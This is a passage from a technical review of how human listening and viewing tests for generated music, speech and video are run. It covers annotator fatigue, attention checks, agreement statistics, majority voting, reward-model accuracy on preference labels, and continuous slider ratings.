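Recent studies also differ in whether they limit sessions by minutes or by number of clips. In *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality* (2021), Lee, Paul and colleagues had each viewer rate 437 videos of five to seven seconds. This took about 90 minutes, so they split the work into three half-hour sessions at least 24 hours apart to avoid fatigue.

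*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) limits each session to ten clips. This Hume AI benchmark tests generated speech and spoken conversation, and draws on more than 800,000 human ratings. Each session mixes clips from different models at random, so a tired annotator is unlikely to penalise one model more than the others. But mixing doesn't stop tired annotators from guessing, and their guesses make good and bad models look more alike. Ten clips could also take 100 seconds or half an hour, so the limit does little to control the length of a session.

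### What changes over a session

The most direct evidence on session length comes from Schatz, Egger and Masuch (2012), in *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue and Reliability*. They ran three laboratory studies in which people rated audio, video and web tasks under different network conditions. To measure fatigue, they gave participants a questionnaire and recorded their blink rates and the electrical activity of their hearts. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable.

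Schatz and colleagues recommend staying within 90 minutes in similar experiments. Their evidence doesn't cover longer sessions, so ratings could still be reliable beyond that point. Peng and colleagues' annotators each heard about six hours of generated speech, which is well over 90 minutes unless they spread the work over several days.

The result may not apply to long songs, even within 90 minutes. A frozen video or a slow web page is easy to notice, and switching between audio, video and web tasks gives people some variety. Comparing songs depends much more on memory, which tiredness could affect sooner.

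In *Listening-Time Relationships in a Subjective Speech Quality Experiment*, Voran examined how listeners' behaviour changes when they can vote at any time. Thirty-five police, fire and ambulance workers heard recordings of about 32 seconds and said whether the speech quality was good enough for mission-critical communications. They completed four sessions, each covering the same 88 speech systems in a new random order, so later sessions didn't contain better or worse systems.

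Listening times fell with each session. In the first session, listeners played a fair number of recordings to the end, but by the fourth they rarely did. Seventeen of the 35 listeners sped up significantly between the first and last sessions, by 2 to 22 seconds per recording, while five slowed down slightly. Those who started slowly tended to speed up the most.

Listeners also became a little stricter, as "yes" votes fell from 64% in the first session to 58% in the fourth. Voran points out that a stricter standard could make people faster, because one bad fault is enough to reject a recording, but approving it means making sure there isn't one. Listeners took 7.9 seconds on average to vote "no" and 11.1 seconds to vote "yes". The researchers made the room quieter between the second and third sessions, which may have made some faults easier to hear, but listeners sped up between the other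 sessions too.

Faster listeners didn't vote less consistently. The most consistent listeners averaged from 5 to 18 seconds per recording, and the three who averaged less than 5 seconds had ordinary consistency. This is only mildly reassuring for long outputs, because someone who judges every song by its first five seconds can be consistent and still miss bad endings.

Voran's consistency measure combines all four sessions, so it can't show whether consistency fell over time. A researcher could check this from the votes by comparing how often each listener gave a system the same answer in sessions 1 and 2 with how often they did so in sessions 3 and 4. The noise level didn't change within either pair.

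Ratings can also drift upwards. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* (Schwarz, Lemaitre and colleagues, 2016) reports a small but statistically significant rise towards the end of a long test of synthetic environmental sounds, and similar effects in a second test, of wind noise recorded inside cars. Schwarz and colleagues hypothesise that listeners got used to the flaws.

So tired listeners don't necessarily give lower scores, which weakens Guo and colleagues' suggestion that fatigue explains why longer speech passages scored lower than shorter ones.

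If listeners do get used to flaws, their pairwise votes could change too. An annotator who has heard an hour of synthetic singing may stop noticing a metallic voice. When only one song in a pair has that flaw, the annotator would then be less likely to choose the other song than at the start of the session. Though the annotator is still paying attention, the vote would depend more on melody and less on the voice.

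### Why most studies can't detect fatigue

A recent listening test shows how hard it is to find fatigue in data collected for another purpose. *How Close to the Theme?* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that continues a piece of game music and can make the new section more or less similar to the original. In each of 30 trials, listeners heard a passage and two continuations, all about ten seconds long, and rated each continuation's similarity to the passage from 0 to 100. Sessions lasted 39 to 56 minutes.

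Listeners rated the continuations that were meant to be similar 2.9 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant. The gap was 1.8 points in the first half of the test and 4.0 in the second. If tired listeners had been guessing more, the gap should have shrunk. But the two halves didn't differ significantly (p = 0.202), so this is weak evidence that listeners stayed alert.

Even a significant difference would have been weak evidence, because every listener heard the trials in the same order, so the second half always contained different music from the first. The continuations in the later trials may have differed more, in which case fatigue could have reduced a real gap of six points to four and produced the same data.

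Shuffling the trials separately for each listener solves this problem, because each piece then comes early for some people and late for others. Lee and colleagues rotated groups of videos so that each group appeared equally often in the first, second and third sessions. They did this to keep the order from biasing the scores, but it would also let a researcher check whether ratings of the same videos became noisier in later sessions.

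Dropout can also hide fatigue. Online annotators can leave early, and the most tired are probably the most likely to do so. The votes from the last half hour then come from people who cope well with long sessions, so average quality may appear steady, or even improve, while many individuals' judgements get worse. Researchers can avoid this by comparing early and late votes only among people who finished, and by reporting how many didn't.

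### Separating fatigue from length

To test this directly, researchers could have half the annotators judge one set of song pairs in the first half hour and a second set in the last half hour, and give the other annotators the two sets in the opposite order, so that every pair is judged both early and late. They would then check how often the early and late votes match those of fresh annotators who judge only a few pairs each.

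Each annotator should also judge some pairs twice, with one pair repeated within the first hour and another within the second, leaving the same gap between the two votes. If annotators contradict themselves more often in the second hour, their judgment has become less reliable. Repeating an early pair at the end of the session isn't enough to show this, because if the vote changes, either vote could be the mistake. Researchers should swap which pairs they repeat early and which late, since some are harder than others.

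To separate the effects of output length and session length, a study has to vary them independently. In two-hour sessions, one group could compare 30-second outputs, with one minute of playback per pair, while another compares three-minute outputs, with six minutes per pair. The first group would make 120 comparisons and the second 20. If votes on the long outputs are less consistent from the first pair, the cause is output length rather than fatigue. If both groups get worse after about an hour, the cause is probably time spent listening. If the group with short outputs gets worse much sooner, the number of decisions may be tiring people.

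Other researchers have varied the amount of work in similar ways. Zequeira Jiménez, Mittag and Möller (2018), in *Effect of Number of Stimuli on Users Perception of Different Speech Degradations*, divided 209 online listeners into groups that received 10, 20 or 40 speech clips per task. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* compared 72 people who scored recorded answers from an English speaking test. Its four conditions differed in how long people worked per day and how long they worked without stopping. A team testing music annotators could use the same distinction to find out whether two one-hour sessions are better than one two-hour session.

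Another option is to have the same people work for different lengths of time. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 students each took tests lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours, in a balanced order. This design prevents differences between people from being mistaken for effects of session length, but it would be expensive with songs.

A long break can help distinguish fatigue from practice. Suppose annotators play 60 seconds of each song at the start of a session and 30 seconds by the end. If they still play 30 seconds when they return the next day, they have probably learned to decide faster or settled into a habit. If they go back to 60 seconds, they were probably tired.

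These experiments would need a lot of listening. Suppose votes match a reference 75% of the time when annotators are fresh. Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% would need about 325 early votes and 325 late ones, even if every vote were independent. An annotator who compares pairs of three-minute songs for two hours provides five votes in the first half hour and five in the last, so the experiment would take 65 annotators and 130 hours of playback. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 250 annotators and 500 hours.

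### Attention checks, breaks and pay

Attention checks are the usual defence against careless votes. For speech tests, the ITU suggests mixing in clips where a recorded voice tells the listener to choose a particular answer, such as "poor". For video, it suggests asking what was on screen, such as which animal appeared. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) provides free software for running speech tests with such checks.

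When a spoken instruction is used as an attention check, placing it near the start of a three-minute song only catches annotators who weren't listening at the start. An instruction near the end catches more of those who stopped listening later, but it also spoils the song, so the researchers can't use the vote. Each such check takes up to three minutes of playback. A question about the last chorus tests attention without altering the song, but annotators who expect such questions may start memorising details instead of judging the music.

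Some checks are also easy to pass by luck. Luo and colleagues twice paired a section from the same piece with one from an unrelated piece, and excluded anyone who rated the unrelated section higher. A listener who guesses has a 25% chance of passing both checks. Six of the 26 listeners failed at least one. If all six were guessing throughout, about two other guessers probably passed and stayed in the data. The checks came at trials 11 and 21 of 32, so neither tested attention in the last third of the session, when listeners were most likely to be tired.

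Even well-placed attention checks mostly detect people who have stopped listening. A tired person who is still listening can follow a spoken instruction or recognise an unrelated tune, but may not remember the first song well enough to compare it with the second. Asking people to compare two slightly different versions of a song, one of which is known to be better, would test this ability more directly.

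The ITU recommends discarding all of a person's votes if they fail a single check. That is reasonable for a two-minute task, but after two hours of songs it may throw away many good votes because of one late lapse. If researchers spread checks through the session, they can instead discard only the votes made after the last check the annotator passed. This works only if annotators were careful at first and then tired, so researchers should still exclude anyone who fails an early check.

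Breaks are easier to arrange, but there is little evidence on how long they should be. Voran's listeners chose how long to rest between sessions, and their total break time ranged from 4 to 24 minutes. Total break time was unrelated to how long they listened or how consistently they voted. But the listeners who felt most tired may have taken the longest breaks, which would hide any benefit. Researchers would have to assign breaks at random to measure it.

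Breaks should come between pairs, because a pause between the two songs in a pair gives the annotator more time to forget the first. Breaks don't help annotators whose minds wander two minutes into the first song after a rest. After a long break, people who give ratings may need a few practice items to get used to the scale again.

Payment affects how people behave once they are tired. A fixed fee per comparison rewards them for stopping listening early, and the temptation probably grows as the session goes on. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but it gives people a reason to keep working when they should stop, or to let songs play while they do something else. A team could pay by the hour and limit each person's daily hours.

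ITU also recommends a bonus for people who rate at least half of the material, because results vary less when the same people judge more of it. Rating half may take only a few minutes if the clips are short, but with 100 pairs of three-minute songs it would take five hours of listening, and many annotators would probably try to do it in one day. Spreading the work over several days, as Lee and colleagues did, would avoid such long sessions while keeping the same annotators.

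Minimum playback times can't make annotators pay attention, and they make fatigue harder to detect. When annotators can stop whenever they like, shorter listening times can be an early sign of fatigue. If the website makes them play both songs in full, it records the full six minutes whether or not they were listening.

A gentler version is to warn people who skip too much. In ITU's example, a message tells viewers that they watched less than 70% of a video and lets them watch it again or continue. More people watch to the end once they know about the warning, and the website still records who chose not to. It can also record whether the annotator switched to another browser tab, although many people listen to music perfectly well while looking at something else.

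## How reliable are the preference labels?

Two annotators who are rested and paying attention can still disagree about which song is better, either because one of them made a mistake or because their tastes differ. A low agreement rate doesn't show which is the cause. Collecting more votes can correct mistakes, but it won't remove differences in taste.

### How often annotators agree

Ma and colleagues collected votes from more than one annotator for 492 pairs in CMI-Pref. Two annotators picked the same track as more musical 72.4% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.447), and agreed on which track better followed the prompt 69.1% of the time (alpha 0.382). Ma and colleagues suggest that judging musical quality is more intuitive and takes less specialised knowledge than judging how well a track follows the prompt.

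In a second round, annotators rejudged all 500 pairs in the test set. They matched the original labels 75.2% of the time on musicality and 75.0% on following the prompt, with alphas of about 0.50. The improvement over 72.4% on musicality could be due to chance. On either question, two experts judging the same pair give different answers about a quarter of the time.

Agreement can be lower for video. *NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video generators can tell a story with several steps, such as a man watering a plant and then going indoors. Three annotators compared each of 600 video pairs and answered three multiple-choice questions about it.

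| Question | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the scene and objects right? | 158 | 361 | 81 |
| Does each event happen? | 226 | 305 | 69 |
| Does each event lead into the next? | 218 | 309 | 73 |

These counts imply that pairs of annotators agreed 46%, 55% and 54% of the time. If there were three equally popular answers, chance agreement would be 33%, so alpha would be only about 0.2 to 0.3. Agreement was lowest on the most basic question, perhaps because the two videos were often about equally accurate on the scene and objects.

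The annotators, graduate students in computer vision, spent three to six minutes on each video, or 180 to 360 hours across the 3,600 viewings. Most of the videos lasted 5 to 12 seconds, so playing them once per viewing would have taken less than 12 hours. The annotators spent the rest of the time replaying the videos, checking them against the prompt and answering the questions. Feng and colleagues call the longer ones long videos because most generators produce even shorter clips, but all of them are much shorter than a song.

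Feng and colleagues also built an automatic metric, which matched the majority answer 63% to 67% of the time when only two of the three annotators agreed and 79% to 81% when all three did. Unanimous pairs probably have clearer differences, and their labels probably contain fewer mistakes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Only a third of the answers were unanimous, so testing a metric on those alone will make it look much better than it is on ordinary pairs.

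*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on narrower questions. Its annotators watched one named object in each video and scored how well it kept its shape and identity (alpha 0.798), how smoothly it moved (0.685) and whether its motion was physically plausible (0.743).

Narrow questions probably help, but the studies differ in several other ways. Zhan and colleagues' annotators gave scores instead of choosing between two videos. They also completed training, passed a trial and studied examples with reference scores. Training can't explain everything, though, because an untrained volunteer's scores correlated fairly well with the trained annotators' averages (0.61 to 0.77).

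The mix of videos also affects alpha. Zhan and colleagues included 1,166 real videos. In their test set, real videos averaged more than 4.7 on every question, while the generators' averages ranged from 1.3 to 4.1. When scores vary this much, shuffled answers would disagree more, so the same amount of actual disagreement produces a higher alpha. Annotators comparing two leading music generators don't get such easy cases.

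None of these studies varied only length, so we can't tell how length affects agreement by comparing their alphas. To test this, researchers could have one group judge pairs of songs from short excerpts and another group judge the same pairs in full.

### What a majority vote can fix

Researchers often collect three votes on each pair and keep the majority's choice. To see how much this helps, suppose that one song in every pair is truly better, and that each annotator picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

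agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.4% gives a p of about 0.835, so each annotator is right 83.5% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two of them are:

majority correct = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to about 93% with three annotators and about 96.5% with five. If the assumptions hold, using three votes instead of one removes more than half of the errors but triples the listening time.

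The benefit of a majority vote disappears if the errors are concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose that 45% of pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and the other 55% are so close that everyone guesses. Two annotators still agree about 72.5% of the time. But a majority of three is right only 72.5% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

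If people disagree because of taste, there may be no errors to remove. If 83.5% of listeners prefer one song in every pair, the rest prefer the other, and everyone reports their preference perfectly, two annotators again agree 72.4% of the time, and a majority of three again picks the more popular song 93% of the time. Nobody has made a mistake, but even when the label matches the more popular song, it is wrong for one listener in six.

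Researchers can better distinguish mistakes from taste by having the same people judge the same pairs again after they've had time to forget their first votes. If annotators disagree only because of independent mistakes, a person's second vote will match their first 72.4% of the time, as often as another annotator's vote would. If they disagree only because of stable tastes, the second vote will always match. Real annotators will fall between these two rates.

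A majority vote can't correct mistakes that everyone makes. Half of the listening times in CMI-Pref were under 14 seconds, so many annotators may have missed the same endings. Suppose nobody hears the endings, and the ending would reverse the verdict in one pair out of five. The annotators still agree 72.4% of the time, because they are all judging the same openings. But a majority of three now picks the better whole song only 76% of the time, and even a thousand votes per pair would raise this to at most 80%. Adding votes doesn't correct order bias either if all the annotators play the same song first.

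### Separating mistakes from taste

Annotators can also record faults and preferences separately. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TasteRoute* while building software that chooses a video generator to suit each user. Nine annotators, five of them professional video creators, judged 3,128 videos lasting 4 to 10 seconds. They first checked each video for garbled text, broken motion, malformed subjects and failures to follow the prompt, and marked it as reject, borderline or accept. Then they ranked up to six videos from the same prompt by personal preference, with ties allowed.

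Before starting, all nine annotators attended a meeting to learn how to apply the checklist. Tam and colleagues gave them no guidance on taste, because they wanted to record how people differ. They also kept each person's verdicts separate, so one annotator could rank a video that another had rejected.

Two annotators preferred the same video 83% to 85% of the time when at least one annotator had rejected one of the videos in the pair. They agreed 64% to 66% of the time when both videos were acceptable but one had a minor fault. When neither video had a fault, they agreed 57% of the time on videos made from text alone and 62% on those that also started from an image, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

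Much of the agreement in a preference dataset may therefore come from bad outputs. As generators improve and fewer outputs have obvious faults, annotators will probably agree less often even if they are just as careful. A fall in alpha from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators have become worse.

Low agreement on good videos may mean that people have different tastes, or that the videos are so close in quality that everyone guesses. Repeat rankings by the same people would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also check whether an annotator's earlier choices predict their later ones better than other people's choices do, which wouldn't be the case if everyone were guessing.

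The group's favorite was a poor guide to any one annotator's favorite. The other annotators' favorite matched a given annotator's first choice only 34% to 55% of the time, compared with 19% to 28% for a random pick. For one prompt, all three annotators ranked the overall winner second. For 7% of requests, the majority preferences formed a cycle, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent.

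Some requests had too many videos for one person to rank at once, so Tam and colleagues split each request's videos into groups that all shared two anchor videos. If one video ranks above both anchors in its group and another ranks below both in a different group, people would probably prefer the first, even though nobody compared the two directly.

The same method could save time with songs. Ten songs fit into two groups of six that share two anchors. If each song is three minutes long, playing both groups takes 36 minutes, and the rankings directly compare 29 of the 45 possible pairs. Comparing those 29 pairs one at a time would take almost three hours. But an annotator who ranks six songs has to remember 18 minutes of music, and recency and order effects, which already complicate a choice between two songs, could be stronger with six.

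A checklist for songs might ask about garbled words, unintended changes of voice and endings that cut off abruptly. Annotators would need to hear the whole song to complete it, but researchers could use their answers to decide which labels to use for which purpose. Developers want every song to pass the checklist but may not want every song to suit the majority's taste.

### What ratings and comparisons each lose

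The ITU warns that ratings shift with the range of material in a test. Listeners tend to use the whole scale regardless of how good the material is, which is called range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how large this effect can be. They started with an earlier test of 187 voices, mostly synthetic but some human, and ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11.

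In the original test, no listener rated any of the top 11 voices 1 out of 5, but many listeners did in a test with only those 11. The voice that came last scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally, although its samples came from the same set of recordings. Listeners used more of the scale, but they still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

The smaller tests were better at separating good voices. Among the 55 pairs of top 11 voices, the original test found only two significant differences, but the final test found 25. Extra ratings can't explain all of the improvement, because the test with 93 voices found 11 differences among the same 11 voices with fewer than half as many ratings per voice as the original.

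This bias can make a model appear to get worse as its rivals improve. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Those studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the bias is only one possible cause of the drop.

Pairwise comparisons avoid most of this problem. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a comparison as the extreme case of narrowing the range, since the listener attends only to the difference between two outputs.

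But comparisons take much more listening. An annotator can rate ten three-minute songs in half an hour of playback, and the ratings put all ten in order. Playing all 45 pairs would take four and a half hours. A vote also gives a narrow win and an overwhelming one the same label.

A single vote can also hide a conflict between two qualities. In CMI-Pref, 18% of annotators' votes favored one track for musicality and the other for following the prompt. Annotators' confidence in their musicality choice averaged 3.3 out of 5 for those votes, compared with 3.7 when both answers favored the same track. If Ma and colleagues had asked only which track was better, the labels would not have shown this conflict.

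Asking annotators to rate both songs after each comparison would record how much better they think one is than the other, and would add only seconds to a six-minute task. The ratings would still drift over time, but the gap between two ratings that one person gives at the same time should drift much less.

### What a reward model learns from noisy labels

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined four public collections of human judgments to train a reward model for music. The table shows how many pairs came from each collection, including those they set aside for testing, and how often the model picked the one people preferred in the test pairs.

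| Collection | Pairs | Who judged | Correct on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15,600 | Crowdworkers | 67.4% |
| SongEval | 2,986 | Professional musicians | 90.8% |
| MusicPrefs | 2,515 | Crowdworkers | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | 699 | Visitors to the site | 80.0% (only 20 pairs) |

AIME, the survey of 10-second clips in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, supplied 71% of TuneJury's 17,554 training pairs. From longer tracks, the researchers kept the ten seconds with the highest average energy, so listeners were unlikely to hear quiet introductions and endings. The survey asked about both preference and fit to a description, and TuneJury learns a single score from the answers to both questions.

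TuneJury picked the winner in 70.9% of 2,035 test pairs. Its accuracy depended strongly on the margin between the two scores. It was right 46% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins, about the same as guessing, and 97% of the time in the tenth with the largest. A developer can use the margin as a measure of confidence, for instance by discarding pairs with small margins.

The 97% figure doesn't show that TuneJury can reliably judge close contests between leading generators. Most of the pairs with the largest margins came from SongEval, which contains ratings of single songs rather than comparisons. Kim and colleagues made pairs from these ratings and kept only those whose average ratings differed by at least half a point, which excluded the hardest choices. None of the Music Arena test pairs had a margin in the top tenth.

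To estimate how well people can predict the votes of Music Arena visitors, two of TuneJury's authors listened to 30 pairs without knowing how the visitors had voted. One matched the votes on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%). TuneJury matched 71.9% of the votes on the full set of 1,340 pairs. It seems to do about as well as a person, but with only 30 pairs the human figures could be off by more than 15 percentage points.

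The two authors agreed with each other on 26 of the 30 pairs, much more often than either agreed with the visitors. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, the authors would each be right about 93% of the time and the visitors about 70%. But colleagues on a music project may share tastes or listen the same way. Visitors also vote on songs made from their own prompts, so they know what they wanted to hear, which the authors can only guess.

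A model can match the labels more often than people match one another. Ma and colleagues' own reward model agreed with CMI-Pref's musicality labels on 78.2% of the test pairs, while annotators who judged the pairs again agreed on 75.2%. This difference could be due to chance, but a model could also have a real lead. If annotators make mistakes independently, their 75.2% agreement implies that each is right about 85.5% of the time. A model that always picked the better song would then match 85.5% of the labels, and one that matched 78.2% would be right about 90% of the time.

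A model could also get the same score by learning the annotators' shared habits. If annotators judge songs by their openings, a model that does the same will match their votes well and misjudge the same songs they do.

A reward model may need little information about a song's structure to predict which track listeners prefer. In a third version of their experiment with the first 10 and 120 seconds of each track, Ma and colleagues cut tracks into 10-second pieces, had the model score each piece separately and averaged the scores. This method can't detect whether a chorus comes in the right place, because the average is the same whatever order the pieces are in. For Music Arena tracks of at least two minutes, it matched 67.0% of the votes, compared with 67.3% when the model processed the first two minutes together. On the longest tracks in CMI-Pref, averaging did slightly better than processing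 the pieces together (74.7% compared with 73.7%).

Processing the audio together raised the share of votes matched from 75.7% to 81.1% on Music Arena tracks of one to two minutes, so votes on those tracks may depend partly on how the music develops. For longer songs, a model with no information about structure can match the votes just as often, so a high match rate is not evidence that a model judges the whole song well.

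A better test would use pairs in which the answer depends on structure, such as a good song and a copy with its verses and choruses shuffled. Kim and colleagues made simpler changes to ten-second music clips. TuneJury's score fell steadily as they added more noise, and it also fell when they played the clips backwards. These results show that the model responds to sound quality and to the order of events over a few seconds, but the clips were too short to test whether it recognises a well-structured song.

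### More pairs or more votes per pair?

Collecting more than one vote per pair takes listening time that a team could use for new pairs. Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs of three-minute songs require 300 hours of playback, which would also cover one vote on each of 3,000 pairs.

Modrzejewski and colleagues set out a minimum protocol for listening tests in their October 2026 tutorial. Researchers should report how they chose the prompts and outputs, who the listeners were and how the audio was played. They should hide the models' names and vary the order for each listener. Each listener should judge several outputs from each model, and several listeners should judge each output, so that the analysis can separate the effects of listeners from those of outputs.

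The protocol also asks for an interval around the difference between models that accounts for both effects. Researchers should correct for multiple comparisons or state that they haven't. If they used an automatic judge to train a model, they should have people judge the same outputs the automatic judge scores.

The protocol has no formula for choosing between more pairs and more votes, but alpha provides a rough one. If two models are evenly matched and each pair gets k votes, then N votes give about as much information about the models' win rates as this many votes on separate pairs:

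effective votes = N / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

With CMI-Pref's alpha of 0.447, three votes on each of 1,000 pairs estimate a win rate about as precisely as 1,580 votes on separate pairs, because repeat votes on the same two songs are partly redundant. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 3,000 votes on separate pairs. A team ranking models therefore usually gains more from new pairs than from repeat votes. Treating the repeat votes as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

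If every pair gets just one vote, the team can't measure agreement. It could instead collect one vote on each of 2,700 pairs and a second vote on 300 of them. That would measure the agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points while losing little precision in the ranking.

Extra votes are more useful when each label matters individually. Other researchers may use a test set for years to check their reward models, so it makes sense to spend more time on each of its labels. Repeat votes also make sense when an output takes much longer to generate than to judge. One of the video models that Feng and colleagues tested took about 110 minutes to generate a five-second video on a single processor.

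A team that collects three votes should keep all of them, not just the winner. A two-to-one split suggests that the songs are close, so the team can train on a target probability of two-thirds rather than 1. Tam and colleagues trained their general model on probabilities they estimated from all the annotators' choices.

Reliability also depends on the number of annotators. If ten annotators provide all 3,000 votes, their tastes may determine the ranking, however many pairs they judge. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a reanalysis of a 2013 speech-synthesis competition, which found that the set of significant differences between systems became stable only with 30 listeners. Music may need more listeners, since people probably disagree more about songs than about the quality of synthetic speech.

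Modrzejewski and colleagues add that low agreement doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison between models. Suppose that in every pair, 55% of listeners prefer model A's song. Two annotators would choose the same song only 50.5% of the time, and alpha would be zero. Yet after 3,000 votes on separate pairs, model A would have a clear lead, with a win rate of 55% and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The same votes would be nearly useless for training a reward model, because it could learn which generator tends to win but not what makes one song better than another.

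## Does rating during playback give better labels?

The recency effect disappeared when Hands and Avons had television viewers rate the picture throughout. If the same is true of songs, rating during playback may keep a bad ending from distorting an annotator's overall rating.

Television engineers have had a method for rating during playback since the 1990s, single-stimulus continuous quality evaluation, in which viewers watch one version with no original beside it. According to *SSCQE (Single Stimulus Continuous Quality Evaluation)* (1996), the method came out of a European Commission project that wanted test conditions closer to home viewing. Researchers soon used sliders to rate other impressions too. *Continuous assessment as a tool for monitoring temporal variations in subjective impressions*, by De Ridder, Hamberg and IJsselsteijn, lists speech quality, sharpness and the feeling of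 presence in 3D television.

### How the slider method works

In ITU's version, each viewer has a slider with 10 cm of travel and no spring, so it stays where the viewer leaves it. Viewers watch the programme once and move the slider whenever their opinion of the quality changes. A computer records the slider's position every half second, which gives 360 readings for a three-minute video. ITU asks for at least 15 non-expert viewers and sessions of 30 to 60 minutes.

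The tester averages all the viewers' readings at each half second to get a curve of quality over time, and can then work out how much of the programme was good, fair or poor. Getting a preference label from slider ratings also requires turning the curve into a single score, a step that ITU's 2023 standard describes as still under study.

The curve also lags behind the video. In *Analysis of Temporal Effects in Quality Assessment of High Definition Video* (Slanina, Kratochvíl and colleagues, 2012), 15 students used a slider to rate clips of 6 to 13 seconds, separated by a grey screen. When a clip was much better or worse than the one before, the students left the slider alone for about a second, then took about five seconds to raise it or six to lower it.

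De Ridder and Hamberg's *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality* (1997) compares slider ratings of a video with separate ratings of very short fragments from it, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that viewers can follow changes almost instantly. Perhaps the quality changed less within that video than between Slanina's unrelated clips, so viewers didn't have to move the slider as far.

Annotators who react as slowly as Slanina's students will record only a fraction of a short drop in quality. Suppose a song's quality falls from 80 to 30 on a 100-point scale for two seconds. An annotator who reacts after one second, and needs six seconds to move the slider the full 50 points, will lower it by only about 17 points before reacting to the recovery.

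Slider ratings can also drift, because viewers may concentrate on moving the slider in the right direction and lose track of where it is on the scale. Slanina and colleagues suspected this when their slider scores correlated poorly with two automatic measures of picture quality (absolute values of 0.25 and 0.51). The correlations were significantly different when another 15 students rated each clip after it had ended.

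Some people forget to move the slider. In *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2017) found that some viewers didn't react when a video froze, and some ignored one freeze but rated the next very harshly. The researchers compared each viewer's curve with everyone else's for the same video, allowing for differences in reaction time. They discarded the most unusual curves but kept those viewers' ratings of other videos. This makes sense for freezes, which everyone dislikes, but an unusual curve for a song may reflect unusual taste.

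Moving a slider also takes attention away from the output. A viewer who glances at the slider may miss something on screen. A listener doesn't need to watch the output, but may still miss a line of the lyrics while deciding whether to rate a moment 60 or 70. The disappearance of the recency effect shows that the slider changes how people judge, but it doesn't show whether they notice more.

### Do slider ratings match ordinary ones?

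Pinson and Wolf (2003), in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, took clips from six earlier experiments on television quality and had 20 new viewers rate them with a slider. In three of those experiments, viewers had compared two versions of a clip on a seven-point scale. In two others, they had rated the original and the processed version separately. The sixth had already used a slider.

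The new test lasted half an hour and included 185 clips of eight or nine seconds. Pinson and Wolf joined the clips into 45-second sequences, mostly ordered from scenes that are easy to compress to hard ones, so that viewers wouldn't have to move the slider far from one clip to the next. Half the viewers saw the sequences in one order and half in another.

Pinson and Wolf had to process the slider readings before using them in place of ordinary scores. They subtracted the rating of each undamaged original, which viewers had also rated without knowing it, from the rating of its damaged version. They averaged the results from both orders and used only the last reading of each clip, when the slider had settled. To put everything on one scale, they stretched and shifted the old scores from each experiment to fit the new ones.

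The new scores then correlated at 0.94 with the old ones, with a typical error of 6 points out of 100. In individual experiments, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. The lowest came from an experiment where nearly all the clips looked good, so ordinary errors were large compared with the differences between clips.

Four laboratories had run one of the original experiments, and one got results unlike the rest. The slider scores correlated with the other three laboratories' scores at 0.90 to 0.93, nearly as well as those three correlated with one another (0.91 to 0.94). So the slider did about as well as the conventional method repeated in another laboratory, but the comparison gives no reason to think it did better.

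The order of the clips affected the ratings. One group saw a clip from a VHS tape near the start, and several of them gave it a perfect rating because they hadn't yet seen studio-quality video in the test. The other group saw it later and gave ratings closer to those of the original viewers. When Pinson and Wolf removed all five VHS clips, the correlation for that experiment rose from 0.89 to 0.99. Annotators who start with a mediocre generated song could likewise rate it too highly because they haven't yet heard a better one.

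Researchers can't subtract the original's rating from a generated song's rating, because a generated song has no original. Omitting this step may do only modest harm, since slider scores explained about 5 percentage points less of the variation on average without it. But Pinson and Wolf's viewers were rating damage to familiar kinds of television, which is easier to agree on than the quality of a melody.

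In *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011), the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, the US government laboratory where Pinson and Wolf worked, calls the slider the fastest method it reviewed, because the test never pauses for votes. The institute adds that researchers have not favoured the slider, perhaps because its data are harder to analyse. The extra speed matters little for songs, since a five-second voting pause adds more than half to the length of an eight-second clip but only about 1% to six minutes of music.

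### How far back the slider reaches

Pinson and Wolf also estimated how much of the preceding video affects a slider reading. Their first piece of evidence was that the new viewers' reading at the end of each clip matched the scores of people who had rated that clip on its own. The new viewers had just watched other clips, so the match should have been worse if those earlier clips still affected the readings much.

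By the sixth experiment, two groups had used sliders to rate the same nine-second segments within different longer sequences. The correlation between the groups' ratings was low for the first three seconds of a segment, but from the seventh second on it stayed between 0.92 and 0.94. There were only 20 segments, and the footage before many of them came from the same video system in both tests.

In a larger test, Pinson and Wolf used the two viewing orders. They predicted each rating in one order from the other group's rating of the same moment, then added both groups' slider positions from some seconds earlier as predictors. The earlier positions improved the prediction up to about 14 seconds back, which suggests that the past still influenced viewers over that span. Results from other versions of the analysis, including one on a continuous one-minute scene, levelled off at about 15 seconds.

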